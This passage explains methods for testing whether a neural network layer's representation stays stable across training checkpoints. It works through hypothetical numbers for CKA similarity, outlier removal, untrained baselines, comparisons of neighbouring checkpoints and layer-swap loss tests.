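| Size of the direct difference, relative to the original | 0.14 | 1.22 |

The results in the first column would support the claim that the layer kept its layout and its linearly recoverable information. Those in the second would refute both parts of that claim and support only the narrower one that the largest component survived. If that component mainly separated punctuation from words, we still wouldn't know whether the rest of what the layer encoded had survived.

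Testing for outliers comes before these comparisons because outliers alone could invalidate the claim of stability. If leaving out the 100 of 10,000 tokens farthest from the mean lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.30, the original score would describe those 100 tokens and not the other 9,900.

The floor matters just as much. If the untrained network had a CKA of 0.20 with the later checkpoint, a score of 0.98 at step 20,000 would mean the layer had covered 98% of the distance to a perfect match. If the untrained network already scored 0.97, the layer would have covered only a third of the distance. If two runs with different seeds also had a CKA of 0.98, the score would be no evidence that anything specific to this run had survived.

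Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints would miss the replacement. Suppose training replaced 30% of the small components every 10,000 steps. Only about 1% of the original ones would remain after the twelve intervals between steps 20,000 and 140,000, yet CKA between neighbouring checkpoints would be 0.994. With the largest component removed, it would be 0.70, making the replacement obvious.

The functional test can disagree with all of these measurements. Suppose the final model has a prediction loss of 2.50, and its loss is 9 with untrained lower layers. The researcher then swaps in the lower layers from step 20,000:

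| Loss after the swap | With a linear map fitted to the activations | Conclusion about function |
|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | Not needed | The upper layers can use the earlier output almost as well as the later one |
| 6.00 | 2.55 | The necessary information was there, but in a different form |
| 6.00 | 5.80 | The claim that function was stable fails, unless a better map exists |

The loss could be 6.00 even if drift is slight everywhere, provided the next layer has large weights on the directions that moved. In that case, the layout would be stable but the function would not. The loss could also be 2.55 after all 400 small components were replaced, if the upper layers make little use of them. That result would support functional stability on general text, but the representation would still have changed.

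The swap tests everything up to the chosen layer at once, so a failure could come from any of the lower layers. A rare failure can also have little effect on the average loss. If 0.1% of the tokens required a skill that the model learned after step 20,000, and the swap raised the loss on those tokens by 10, the average would rise by only 0.01. The researcher would have to measure the loss on those tokens separately to see that the layers from the earlier checkpoint lacked the skill.
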